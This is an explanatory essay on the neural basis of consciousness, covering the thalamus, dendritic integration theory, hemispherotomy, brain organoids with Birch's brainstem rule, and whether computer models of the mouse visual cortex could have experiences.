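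The frequency of stimulation can determine whether it raises or lowers consciousness. *Frequency-selective control of cortical and subcortical networks by central thalamus* reports that stimulating sleeping animals at 40 or 100 pulses per second woke most of them. Ten pulses per second made four out of seven freeze as if they were having an absence seizure, and then they went back to sleep. In *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) later stimulated the central lateral nucleus to reduce consciousness, the opposite of their aim in their first experiment.

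There is much less evidence from humans. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a 2025 systematic review, found that most of the evidence on the central lateral nucleus came from animals. Nicholas Schiff and colleagues made one minimally conscious patient more responsive by stimulating the central thalamus, but that patient already showed some signs of awareness.

None of these results shows that the thalamus is constitutive of consciousness. Stimulating it might instead trigger activity elsewhere in the brain that produces consciousness. Grady and colleagues note that stimulating many parts of the brain, and even nerves outside it, can rouse an animal. It is also hard to tell what a roused monkey experiences. People in a vegetative state open their eyes too, though the monkeys' reaching and the recovery of signals between their cortical areas make the case that they were conscious more convincing.

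### Recordings from the human thalamus

People can report what they see, so recording from their thalamus avoids some of these problems. Fang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, recorded simultaneously from the thalamus and prefrontal cortex while patients looked for images they saw only some of the time. Early responses were stronger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei, in the inner thalamus, than in the ventral nuclei. Activity in these inner nuclei also synchronised with activity in the prefrontal cortex.

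The team interprets this to mean that the inner thalamus acts as a gate, letting information into consciousness by driving the prefrontal cortex. According to The Psychologist, they think that in humans the cortex then adds richness, such as emotion and self-awareness. This would give the thalamus a more basic role than the cortex, although that conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from their data.

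A simpler explanation is that the patients were sometimes more alert. Alertness would make the inner thalamus more active and a faint image easier to see, even if the thalamus played no part in the experience. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* warns that comparing seen with unseen images can't usually separate experience from the arousal, attention and expectation that precede it. This doubt applies especially to early activity. The patients also had to report what they saw, which may explain some of the prefrontal activity.

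PsyPost's *neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* adds that doctors had placed the electrodes for medical reasons, so the team may have missed important regions. In particular, comparing the thalamus with the prefrontal cortex provides little evidence about the posterior hot zone. Signals from the visual cortex might have reached the thalamus first.

*Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound* (2025) reports a more direct test of cause and effect. Researchers aimed ultrasound at four parts of the thalamus in healthy people who were trying to recognise faint objects. Stimulating the lower front part improved their recognition. This shows that the thalamus can influence perception, and it avoids the problem of studying only patients. But the most effective part doesn't correspond neatly to the inner nuclei in Fang's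 study, and better recognition doesn't show that the experience itself occurs in the thalamus.

### How two inputs meet in one neuron

Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum, who appear under Birch's position R2, have proposed a mechanism by which the thalamus could make cortical activity conscious. Their dendritic integration theory concerns the large pyramidal neurons whose cell bodies lie in layer 5, deep in the cortex. Each neuron has a long branch, the apical dendrite, which rises towards the surface and ends in a tuft of smaller branches.

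Signals coming up from the senses arrive mostly near the neuron's cell body, while feedback from higher areas arrives mostly at the tuft, at its other end. When someone looks for a friend in a crowd, for example, a neuron might receive signals about the outline of a face near its cell body and signals about the friend's expected appearance at its tuft.

The tuft is so far from the cell body that feedback arriving there would normally have little effect on whether the neuron fires. But Larkum (2013) explains that the neuron can start electrical signals in two places. It produces ordinary, very brief spikes near the cell body, and it can also produce a calcium spike near the tuft. The calcium spike lasts up to 50 milliseconds in slices of brain tissue and makes the cell body fire repeatedly. A neuron that receives both kinds of input at about the same time can therefore respond with a burst,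 while either kind alone produces a much weaker response.

According to *Dendritic integration theory* (Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru, 2020), signals from the thalamus control whether the neuron can combine its two streams of input. These signals come from higher-order nuclei, which mainly exchange signals with the cortex rather than relay them from the senses. When these nuclei are active, a calcium spike near the tuft can reach the cell body. When they are inactive, the feedback still arrives at the tuft but hardly affects what the neuron does.

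*Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* (Aru, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) uses this mechanism to explain why people need to be in the right state, such as being awake, to experience any particular content. The layer 5 neurons carry the content but can combine it with feedback only in the right state. They send signals to other parts of the cortex and back to the thalamus, so their bursts link the loops within the cortex to the loops between cortex and thalamus.

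### How anaesthesia uncouples the neuron

Suzuki and Larkum tested part of this idea in mice in 2020. They used light to activate the far ends of the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells. This made the cell bodies fire strongly in awake mice, but not under any of three anaesthetics. Silencing the higher-order thalamus had the same effect as the anaesthetics, as did blocking certain slow-acting receptors for glutamate and the receptors for acetylcholine. These two chemical messengers help to keep the far ends of the dendrites coupled to the cell bodies.

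This result could explain why many neurons in the cortex of an anaesthetised animal still respond to sounds and touches, while feedback between areas breaks down. If most feedback arrives at the tufts, uncoupling them from the cell bodies would block it and leave the forward signals mostly intact. Similar uncoupling seems to occur in slow-wave sleep and absence seizures.

It is less clear that experience consists in this coupling. According to Closer to Truth's *dendritic integration theory*, Aru and colleagues suggest that consciousness is "possibly even synonymous with" this integration. But Lamme could accept all of Suzuki and Larkum's findings and say that the coupling matters only because it lets feedback work. Workspace theorists could say the same about the broadcast. The experiment is much stronger evidence for a claim about how anaesthetics affect neurons than for one theory of consciousness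 over the others.

Evidence linking the mechanism to perception also comes mainly from rodents. Naoya Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to report when something moved a whisker. Changing the activity of the apical dendrites changed how strong the movement had to be for the mice to report it. But as with blindsight, a mouse might become readier to respond without any change in what it feels. *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026), a review posted online without peer review, calls the theory promising but "largely theoretical".

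### Could the thalamus itself produce experience?

In dendritic integration theory, the thalamus opens a gate inside cortical neurons. Other theorists give it a larger role. In 1995, Joseph Bogen proposed that the intralaminar nuclei of the thalamus are central to the mechanism that makes experience subjective. Lawrence Ward later argued that the cortex works out the contents of experience and synchronised activity in the thalamus turns them into an experience.

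The intralaminar nuclei are small but have large effects because they receive signals from the brainstem, the superior colliculus and the basal ganglia, and send signals to large areas of cortex. *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* attributes much of this reach to matrix cells, thalamic neurons that send signals widely to the upper layers of the cortex. Core cells, the other type, send more focused signals, such as those from the eyes to V1.

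But a structure can broadcast signals effectively without being where experience occurs. The matrix cells send signals to the layer that contains the tufts of the layer 5 neurons, so they could also play the role that dendritic integration theory requires. On that theory, stimulating the intralaminar nuclei would rouse a monkey by recoupling its cortical neurons. Redinbaugh and colleagues saw the deep layers of the cortex become active again when the monkeys woke, so their results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit Ward's.

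Rodolfo Llinás and others hold the simplest version of the thalamocortical account, in which experience depends on the whole loop between the thalamus and the cortex, and neither has priority.

### People and animals with a damaged thalamus

People can stay conscious after large strokes in the thalamus, although each of these theories predicts that destroying it would end experience. Sattin and colleagues cite severe damage to both sides of the thalamus without a loss of consciousness. Grady and colleagues report that injuries entirely within the thalamus don't abolish wakefulness. Thalamic injuries that caused a coma or something close to it had extended into the midbrain and pons. Injuries to the inner, rear part of the thalamus made people only mildly less alert.

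Animals have survived with even less of the thalamus. Surgeons removed almost all of it from cats, leaving only the lateral geniculate nuclei, and the cats were awake and moving within one to three days, though their cortex took ten days to recover a normal waking rhythm. In another experiment, rats with nearly all of the thalamus destroyed still spent normal amounts of time asleep and awake. Their brain waves were also largely normal, although they lacked the short bursts of activity called sleep spindles.

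There is strong evidence that the brain can wake the cortex without the thalamus. When researchers stimulated the brainstem of lightly anaesthetised rats, the cortex switched to a waking pattern. Numbing the thalamus didn't prevent this, but numbing the basal forebrain returned the cortex to a sleep-like pattern.

Defenders of the thalamus can reply that being awake isn't the same as having experiences. Grady and colleagues themselves accept that connections between thalamus and cortex matter for the contents of consciousness. The best-known case supporting the thalamus's role is Karen Ann Quinlan, an American woman who spent ten years in a vegetative state, with cycles of sleeping and waking but no sign of awareness. When Hannah Kinney and colleagues examined her brain after her death, they found much more severe damage in the thalamus than in the cortex, while the brainstem's arousal areas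 were largely intact.

Quinlan's cortex was damaged as well, so her case doesn't isolate the effect of damage to the thalamus. This problem is common in patients with severe brain injuries. Lutkenhoff and colleagues (2015) compared 143 such patients with 96 healthy volunteers and found that the patients had lost tissue in every deep structure measured, including the thalamus, basal ganglia and brainstem.

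The other reply is that strokes rarely destroy the whole thalamus. A patient who can still talk about what they see may have enough of the intralaminar nuclei left to keep the loops working. This is reasonable for the human cases but weaker for the cats and rats, which had lost almost the whole thalamus. Those who hold that the thalamus is necessary for experience would have to say that these animals were awake and active without experiencing anything. They may be right, but if they don't accept the animals' behaviour as evidence of experience, they can't then rely on the reaching and blinking of Redinbaugh's monkeys as proof of it.

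A person who had lost all the intralaminar nuclei on both sides and could still describe what they saw would be strong evidence against Bogen's theory. If the same person had also lost the other higher-order nuclei, dendritic integration theorists would have to explain what kept the layer 5 neurons coupled. Acetylcholine from the basal forebrain might help. The thalamus would then be one of several structures that enable consciousness, and a model without it could still be conscious.

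### What a cortical model would have to lack

On most of these views, it would make little difference if a modeller left out the lateral geniculate nucleus and, for example, fed recorded visual signals straight into V1. The important nuclei are those that exchange signals with many areas of cortex or control how the cortex responds to feedback. The table shows what a model of the cortex would have to lack for each view to imply that it has no experience.

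| View | What the model must lack | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamus and cortex produce experience together | Two-way connections with the thalamus, above all with the intralaminar, medial and other higher-order nuclei | Code that receives signals from the cortex and sends back signals that depend on them |
| The thalamus produces experience | The intralaminar nuclei for Bogen; for Ward, the main thalamic nuclei and their synchronised activity | A simulated thalamus, even a simplified one |
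| Dendritic integration theory | The firing zone near the tuft, or its coupling to the cell body | A rule that strongly boosts a neuron's output when forward signals and feedback coincide |
| The cortex alone produces experience | Something within the cortex itself | Depends on the cortical theory |

A cortical model without any thalamus is safest on the first two views, even if it receives recorded thalamic signals. A careful modeller should still leave out all the higher-order nuclei, not just the central lateral nucleus. Fang's recordings also point to the medial nuclei, and Tasserie's experiment involved the centromedian nucleus, which is also intralaminar. For a model of the visual cortex, the nuclei to leave out would include the pulvinar.

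Dendritic integration theory gives less reason to think that leaving out the thalamus would make a model safe. The full theory involves loops through the thalamus, so the model would lack part of the mechanism. But if the coupling inside each neuron is what matters, the thalamus is needed only to keep that coupling switched on. A programmer could do the same with a constant input or by changing one number in the equations for the dendrite, and removing the thalamus would then make the model no safer.

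Researchers have already simulated networks of layer 5 neurons, each with one compartment for the tuft and another for the cell body. According to the August 2026 review, integrated information in one such network was highest when diffuse thalamic input produced synchronised bursts that varied over time. This shows how easily a modeller can include much of what the theory requires without setting out to simulate a conscious brain, though it doesn't show that the network was conscious.

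On this theory, models with simpler neurons are safer. Many models treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. A point neuron has no separate tuft and no calcium spike, so even a very large network of them would lack the proposed mechanism. A modeller who needs detailed dendrites could keep the two compartments uncoupled, much as an anaesthetic does, but this would prevent them from studying how feedback affects the neurons.

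Neither precaution helps if the theory is wrong about cells. A network of point neurons can still have feedback between visual areas, which is what worries Lamme, and it could broadcast information as workspace theorists describe. These theorists care about what the signals do, and a layer 5 neuron is only one way to do that.

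## Disconnected hemispheres and brain organoids

A model of the cortex leaves out the thalamus and the brainstem, and living human cortex can also lack connections to them. Surgeons sometimes disconnect half of a child's cortex to stop seizures but leave it inside the skull, and biologists grow small pieces of cortex from stem cells. Such tissue usually can't produce speech or movement, so researchers must judge whether it has experiences from its structure and activity alone.

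### Half a cortex cut off from the world

Some children have dozens of seizures a day that begin in one damaged hemisphere and disrupt both. If drugs don't help, surgeons may remove that hemisphere or perform a hemispherotomy, in which they cut its connections to the brainstem, thalamus, basal ganglia and other hemisphere but leave the tissue in place with its blood supply. Surgeons now prefer hemispherotomy because it causes fewer complications. Many of the children recover well, and the hemisphere that is still connected lets them move, think and say how they feel.

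The disconnected hemisphere receives no signals from the senses, except in some cases from the nose, and it can't move any muscles. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether a system that can neither sense the world nor act on it could be conscious. Dreams make the idea less strange, because sleepers have vivid experiences while mostly cut off from their surroundings. Theodor Rüber, who studies epilepsy in Bonn, says in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that he always imagined any experience in the isolated hemisphere would feel like dreaming.

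Other operations leave the question open. People who have had a whole hemisphere removed are still conscious, so one hemisphere can be enough, but their remaining hemisphere is still connected to the brainstem. Split-brain surgery separates the hemispheres from each other but leaves each connected to the structures beneath it.

Brain scans at first made an island of awareness look more likely. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) studied two young patients. The isolated hemisphere received less blood, but its activity still formed organised networks. The team concluded that its level of consciousness was lower. Rüber and Tobias Bauer later analysed scans of 26 people, some of whom had had the operation 19 years earlier. According to Scientific American, they found all seven of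 the brain's main networks in the isolated hemisphere, including the default mode network, which is active when people daydream or think about themselves. Their study was a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed.

These networks are weak evidence of experience, because they also persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, and psychedelic drugs can disrupt them while people have vivid experiences. Many isolated hemispheres are also badly damaged. *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere*, a study of 28 patients, could analyse the isolated hemisphere in only nine, because the others had too little intact tissue.

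### Slow waves in ten children

Functional MRI tracks blood flow, so it can't show whether a hemisphere's neurons are firing in a waking or a sleeping pattern. To find out, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, compared EEG recordings of ten children before and after surgery (*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, 2025).

Surgeons had disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of the children. In the other three, they had disconnected only the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes on one side, which make up that side's posterior hot zone. The children were between two and 11 years old at the first recording. The second recording took place seven months to almost three years after the operation. During both recordings, the children lay awake on a bed or in a parent's arms, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons.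 A neurologist removed every stretch that contained epileptic activity, which left at least three minutes of recording for each child.

After surgery, slow waves of less than two cycles per second became stronger in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. In nine, these waves were also stronger there than in the matching part of the other hemisphere. While the children were awake, half of their cortex, or a large part of it, produced the kind of activity that normally occurs in deep sleep.

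The team also calculated the spectral exponent, which measures the balance between slow and fast activity. Slow waves usually have more power than fast ones, and the decline roughly follows the formula

power ∝ frequency^β

where β is the exponent. If β is −1, doubling the frequency halves the power, so the signal has 20 times as much power at one cycle per second as at 20. If β is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and the same ratio is 400. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate more. Because the exponent measures a balance, it depends less on how much tissue is left than the raw strength of the waves does. Researchers have also tested it on people who were conscious but couldn't respond normally, including people dreaming under ketamine and people with locked-in syndrome.

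Colombo and colleagues interpreted the exponents by comparing them with those of 44 healthy children who fell asleep during a daytime recording. Sleep researchers divide sleep without rapid eye movements into three stages, from N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest.

| Part of the cortex | Exponent before surgery | Exponent after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| The part surgeons disconnected | Between wakefulness and N1 | Between N2 and N3 |
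| The matching part of the other hemisphere | Closest to wakefulness | Closest to wakefulness |

After surgery, the exponent was more negative on the disconnected side in all ten children. In nine, it fell outside the healthy children's waking range. In the tenth, it was lower than all but one of the healthy children's waking values.

The connected hemisphere serves as a control. In a full hemispherotomy, it also loses all its connections to the other hemisphere, yet it didn't slow down significantly. The disconnected cortex therefore probably slowed because it had lost its input from beneath the cortex, including the arousal drive. This agrees with experiments in which pieces of animal cortex produced slow waves after researchers isolated them or kept them alive in a dish. Massimini calls slow waves the cortex's "default state". Before this study, nobody had shown that human cortex could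 stay in that state for years.

### Why the inference is only provisional

Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. They have good reasons besides the resemblance to sleep. Slow waves disrupt communication between areas, which is necessary for experience according to several theories, and the dream studies found that people are less likely to report a dream when these waves are strong.

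But people in deep sleep sometimes dream. In one large survey, sleepers reported no experience in only about 70% of awakenings from N3, so an exponent near the N3 range can't rule experience out. Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are awake and conscious even though their EEGs contain strong slow waves. Some people under sedation or on psychedelic drugs also have experiences during slow waves. Researchers know about these exceptions because the people could respond or describe their experiences later, which an isolated hemisphere can't do.

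The isolated cortex isn't in normal sleep either. It produces no sleep spindles, which depend on the thalamus, and its slow waves are smaller and longer than those of healthy sleepers. Large, steep slow waves are more common before people report dreams, and small, shallow ones are more common before they report nothing. The waves in the isolated cortex seem to be small and shallow, which may make experience less likely, but the team used only 19 electrodes and would need many more to confirm the type of wave.

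A scalp recording could also miss a small area of waking activity, of the kind that sometimes occurs during sleepwalking. In one patient whose surgeons had isolated part of a frontal lobe, electrodes inside the skull instead recorded a local pattern associated with very deep anaesthesia and coma, but a single case doesn't establish what happens in a whole hemisphere.

A better test would be to stimulate the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its response is. This method can detect consciousness even when slow waves are strong. In patients whose isolated hemisphere still receives signals from the nose, researchers could also check whether the hemisphere responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar smells. A difference would be interesting but not conclusive, since people with blindsight may distinguish stimuli in a similar way without being aware of them.

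### What hemispherotomy says about the accounts

An isolated hemisphere contains half of everything the cortical accounts require, including a frontal lobe and a posterior hot zone. If it has no experience, cortex in that condition is not enough by itself. Midbrain and thalamocortical theorists would both expect it to have none, because the surgeons have cut the cortex off from the structures those theorists consider essential.

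Cortical theorists can accept it just as easily. Birch compares the surgery to unplugging a power cable. The cortex might still be the only structure that constitutes consciousness, even if it can't work without that connection.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to restore a waking pattern of activity in the isolated hemisphere without reconnecting it. If it then responded to a magnetic pulse as a waking brain does, cortical theorists would have strong reasons to think it was conscious, while midbrain theorists would still have none. The experiment would be hard to justify on a patient, because success might create a conscious being that nobody could talk to or comfort. Modellers do something similar whenever they simulate isolated cortex and supply the missing drive.

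### Cortical organoids and premature babies

An organoid is a small piece of tissue that biologists grow from stem cells to model an organ. Cortical organoids contain the kinds of cells found in a developing cortex. Unlike a hemisphere isolated by hemispherotomy, they have never belonged to a body or received signals from eyes and ears, so some doubts about whether organoids could be conscious don't apply to the isolated hemisphere.

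Trujillo and colleagues (2019) grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded their electrical activity every week. The organoids were silent for long periods and then produced short bursts in which many neurons fired together. Over the months, the bursts became stronger and more frequent, and the gaps between them became less regular.

The EEGs of premature babies show a broadly similar pattern. Trujillo's team trained a statistical model on the babies' data alone to estimate age from EEG features, then applied it to the organoids. For organoids older than 25 weeks, the estimates were better than chance and correlated moderately with the organoids' real ages.

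Birch calls this result a "wake-up call", but warns that it doesn't prove the organoids resembled babies' brains. The model used any similarity that helped it estimate age, and didn't measure how similar the two kinds of activity were overall. A model that estimated children's ages from their height might also put young trees in roughly the right order of age, even though trees aren't much like children. The organoids were far smaller than a baby's brain and had no brainstem or blood vessels.

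Another reason for caution about the bursts is that the silences between them may result partly from the organoid being a small piece of cortex without outside input. Colombo and colleagues note that small slabs of isolated animal cortex also have long silent periods, while larger slabs produce continuous slow waves. Small size and isolation wouldn't explain why the organoid's activity changed with age, which does suggest development.

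Even a close match with premature babies might not tell us whether an organoid was conscious, because researchers disagree about when human experience begins. Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed that organoids need no extra regulation until they resemble the brain of a 20-week fetus. Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann suggested treating fetuses as potentially sentient from 12 weeks, when the first known connections from the thalamus reach tissue just beneath the developing cortex. In *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, Birch and Browning (2020) reject both ages as guides to organoids. They would look directly for signs of sentience in organoids and use the results to improve policies on fetuses.

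### Organoids in 2026

Biologists can now grow organoids that model many parts of the nervous system, including the thalamus, hypothalamus, midbrain, cerebellum and spinal cord. Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University had 500 to 600 organoids growing when Undark (2026) visited. Some modelled the brainstem. At about a month old, these were roughly a millimetre wide and contained millions of cells.

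Researchers also join organoids of different regions into larger structures called assembloids. Kathuria's team has reported a multi-region organoid with tissue from all the major brain regions and rudimentary blood vessels, and compared its activity to that of a fetal brain at 40 days. This bears on Birch's doubts about organoids in 2024, which were partly that they contained only cortex and had no blood flow. But rudimentary vessels aren't a working circulation, and brainstem tissue doesn't necessarily function as a brainstem.

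Birch describes a study in which organoids grew nerve fibres into a piece of mouse spinal cord and made the attached muscle contract. In another, cortical organoids spontaneously developed optic vesicles, the structures from which eyes form. Biologists can keep organoids alive for much longer than Trujillo did. The Transmitter's *Organoids* includes a report on human brain organoids that had reached five years of age and another on organoids that grew in mice that had no cortex of their own. A mouse is already sentient, so an implant raises questions about how the mouse's feelings might change rather than whether a sentient being is present.

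Free-standing organoids are still crude. *Neural Organoids* (2026), an article in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, says they grow to at most about four millimetres across, because oxygen can't spread far through tissue without a blood supply, and their centres often die. Their cells also develop at the wrong times. The stem-like cells that build a normal cortex make neurons for its deep layers first and its upper layers later. Live Science's *Scientists just discovered a big limitation in lab-grown minibrains* reports that in organoids, about a third of these cells could make only one of the two kinds.

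### Birch's brainstem rule

Birch wants a warning sign that researchers can recognise without first agreeing on a theory. The brainstem is a natural place to look because cortical and midbrain theorists agree that a person without a functioning one isn't sentient, a point he also uses in his argument from brain death. Most organoids of the kind he discusses are small pieces of cortex with nothing that works like a brainstem, so he concludes that they aren't sentience candidates.

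Under Birch's brainstem rule, an organoid of any size is a sentience candidate if it develops a functioning brainstem that regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles, or if it is connected to a brainstem taken from an animal. The brainstem must include the midbrain, because the rule relies on the possibility that Merker, Panksepp or Solms is right. Birch also counts an artificial equivalent of a brainstem.

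Birch argues that an organoid's lack of a body doesn't mean it can't be harmed. People can feel pain in a limb they have lost, which shows that the brain can produce pain without any signal from the painful part. We can be confident that destroying a person's brainstem ends their sentience, but not that removing their body would end it if the brainstem kept working. An organoid with a working brainstem might be similar to what was left of that person, except that biologists would have grown it from cells.

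Birch proposes the rule as a sufficient condition for being a sentience candidate. An organoid that meets it may still not be sentient, because the midbrain account may be false. Other organoids may be candidates under other theories, so failing to meet the rule doesn't prove that an organoid is safe. The argument from brain death doesn't show that the brainstem is indispensable, because it doesn't cover a cortex that something else keeps awake.

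The requirement for sleep-wake cycles creates a gap of this kind. Suppose researchers kept a large cortical organoid in a waking pattern with a constant electrical or chemical signal. The signal would maintain arousal without regulating it, and the organoid would never sleep, so it might not meet Birch's rule as written. But a cortical theorist would have no reason to think an organoid must sleep to have experiences while awake. Birch seems aware of this danger, because he separately urges caution about any artificial system that coordinates the activity of an organoid's cortex.

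An earlier proposal by Birch and Browning covers this case better. They would regulate research on an organoid if it contained any structure or mechanism that is sufficient for conscious experience according to a serious and credible theory. That test is harder to apply, because someone has to work out what each theory requires, but it doesn't depend on one part of the brain.

### Is the rule too narrow, or is precaution premature?

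The replies to Birch's summary of his book include *How inclusive is the brainstem rule? Partiality beyond consensus*, by Charlotte Gauvry and Nurida Boddenberg (2026). As the title indicates, they question whether the rule is as inclusive as its basis in common ground suggests.

In at least one respect, the rule fits midbrain theories much better than cortical ones. Cortical theorists can accept it as a precaution, but on their view it identifies the wrong organoids. It would flag a brainstem organoid with no cortex, which they would expect to feel nothing, and it could miss a cortical organoid that a constant signal kept awake. Birch's position is still consistent, because the rule is only meant to be sufficient, but a regulator who used the rule alone would in effect be siding with the midbrain account.

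*Neural Organoids* argues, by contrast, that precautions are premature. It says that calling organoid sentience "possible" may mean only that nobody has ruled it out, or that there is a realistic chance of it, and that only the second claim could justify restrictions. At present, cortical organoids lack sensors that detect injury, circuits that combine different senses, and any behaviour from which to infer pain. They also lack the separate, specialised regions that most theories of consciousness assume. Restrictions could also slow research that may lead to treatments for brain disorders.

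For most present-day organoids, this position is close to Birch's, because he also denies that typical cortical organoids are sentience candidates. The main disagreement is about when to start worrying. *Neural Organoids* suggests that precautions should become stricter when warning signs, such as working circuits between thalamus and cortex, match the predictions of more than one theory. Birch thinks one credible theory is enough. An organoid with a working midbrain and no cortex might therefore meet his standard but not the paper's.

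Birch's threshold is better for a rule meant to avoid creating experience by accident. The theories disagree so deeply about the brain that requiring two of them to agree could mean that the midbrain account never triggers a precaution. The article is more persuasive about measurement. Researchers developed their tests of consciousness on people, and a test that works on a human brain may give a meaningless result for tissue with a different structure. But if the tests are unreliable for organoids, a reassuring result is also less trustworthy. The absence of pain sensors is only weak evidence against experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

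### Leaving out the brainstem but keeping its effect

Leaving out a structure doesn't always remove its effect. The cortex can regain a waking pattern without the brainstem's drive, as the cats with severed brainstems showed. After hemispherotomy, however, the disconnected cortex loses that pattern, as far as anyone can tell.

Many cortical models resemble the cats more than the children. They contain no brainstem, but their programmers supply background input that keeps the simulated neurons active. The evidence that an isolated hemisphere is probably unconscious consists mainly of slow waves, so it doesn't apply to a model in a waking pattern, which lacks them.

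What counts as replacing the brainstem depends on what one thinks the brainstem does. If it only keeps the cortex awake, random signals might fully replace it. But they can't replace the decision-making that Merker attributes to the upper brainstem, or the two-way exchange that the thalamocortical account requires. Birch's phrase "functional equivalent" could refer to any of these functions, so a regulator who used it would have to specify which one the substitute must perform.

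To assess a model, we therefore need to know which regions it includes, what the programmer put in place of the missing ones, and what pattern of activity results. If a faithful model of the cortex received no drive and settled into slow waves, the case against its having experiences would be about as strong as it is for an isolated hemisphere. But a cortex in this sleep-like state can't be used to study how a waking animal sees, so most visual research would have to leave out something else as a safeguard.

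## Computer models of the mouse visual cortex

Neuroscientists model the mouse visual cortex in two different ways. A digital twin is a trained network that predicts how recorded neurons in a real animal would respond to new stimuli. A circuit simulation calculates each neuron's activity from the signals it receives from other neurons. Both can respond to a film much as a mouse's visual cortex would, but the neurons in a twin may have no effect on one another. This difference matters because most theories hold that consciousness depends on how neurons interact. A regulator who asked only which region the models represent would miss it and treat them alike.

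### How the digital twin works

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a digital twin on recordings from eight mice watching films. The mice's heads were held still, but they could walk on a treadmill. According to Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, many clips came from action films such as *Mad Max*, because mice mainly see movement. The team recorded more than 900 minutes of activity from about 66,000 neurons in V1 and five higher visual areas.

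Only the mice's excitatory neurons produced a protein that glows when a neuron is active, so the recordings contain nothing from inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of others. A microscope scanned the excitatory neurons six or seven times a second, which is too slow to show single spikes or the calcium spikes that dendritic integration theory relies on.

The network has four modules. The perspective module uses the position of the mouse's pupil to calculate how the image on the screen falls on the retina. The modulation module receives the mouse's running speed, the diameter of its pupil and how fast that diameter is changing. The core combines the outputs of these two modules into 512 visual features for each position in the image. The readout module turns the features into a predicted response for each neuron.

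Most of the computation happens in the core, which has two stages. The forward stage detects patterns across the image and over several frames. The recurrent stage keeps a memory of earlier frames, and its units receive one another's previous states. But it sends nothing back to the forward stage.

The readout module calculates each neuron's response with a short formula:

response = exp(w · h + b)

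Here h is the list of feature values at the neuron's position in the image, w lists the weights that determine how strongly each feature affects the neuron, and b sets the neuron's baseline. Suppose there were only two features, with values of 2 and 1, and a neuron had weights of 0.5 and −1 and a baseline of 0. Its response would be exp(1 − 1) = 1. If the first feature's value doubled, the response would rise to exp(2 − 1), or about 2.7.

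This formula does not include any other neuron's response, so deleting half of the trained twin's neurons would not change how the other half respond. The neurons are more like thousands of gauges attached to one machine than like a population of cells, so any processing that might matter for experience would have to occur in the core.

### How accurate the twin is

Wang's team measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. Even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1, because a real neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same stimulus. The team therefore divided each correlation by an estimate of the highest possible value. If two-thirds of the variation in a neuron's averaged response came from the film and the rest was noise, the highest possible correlation would be √(2/3), or about 0.82. A model with a correlation of 0.6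 would then score 0.73.

To model a new mouse, the researchers kept the trained core and fitted only the other three modules. The median score across neurons passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of recordings from that mouse. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour to reach that score. The twin also predicted responses to moving dots, noise patterns and other stimuli absent from its training. For the 11% of neurons most selective for lines at a particular angle, the preferred angle in the twin differed from the one in the mouse by a median of 4 degrees.

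This makes a twin very useful for experiments that would exhaust a mouse. For example, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening more than a million images for each neuron. Its first stated limitation is that the conclusions rest mainly on predicted rather than measured responses. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their twin covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that watch passively.

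### What running speed and pupil size contribute

The twin gets information about the brainstem's arousal systems only through running speed and pupil size. A mouse's pupils widen when it becomes more alert, and its visual cortex responds differently when it runs. The modulation module condenses the running speed and pupil size data into eight numbers and sends them to the recurrent stage of the core.

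These numbers adjust the twin's responses, but the twin can run without them. Removing the modulation module reduced accuracy by only 2.8%, whereas removing the arousal drive from a real cortex would put it into a sleep-like state. The numbers also come from outside the twin. If the input is a film of a hawk, nothing in the twin makes the pupils widen, so the experimenter has to decide whether to enter a larger pupil size.

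### A simulation of V1 made of neurons

Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Brain Science published a model of V1 in 2020. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations*, a later study that uses the model, reports that it has 230,924 neurons. These neurons, both excitatory and inhibitory, fill a cylinder that runs through all the layers of the cortex.

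The simulation comes in two versions. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, each neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position and connections. The simpler version uses only point neurons, which have no branches. In the detailed version, neurons near the centre have branches, which the programmers divide into compartments with separate voltages. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives the number of these detailed neurons as about 52,000. Surrounding them are 179,000 point neurons, so that the detailed neurons at the edge have neighbours to exchange signals with.

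Visual input comes from a module that imitates the lateral geniculate nucleus, the thalamus's visual relay. The module converts any film into spikes and sends them to V1. Unlike a real thalamus, it receives no signals back.

Billeh's team could change the wiring between the model's neurons and compare the resulting activity with recordings from mice. They used this to predict how neurons in the visual cortex connect, and other researchers later confirmed some of the predictions. This experiment can't be done with Wang's twin because it has no wiring between neurons.

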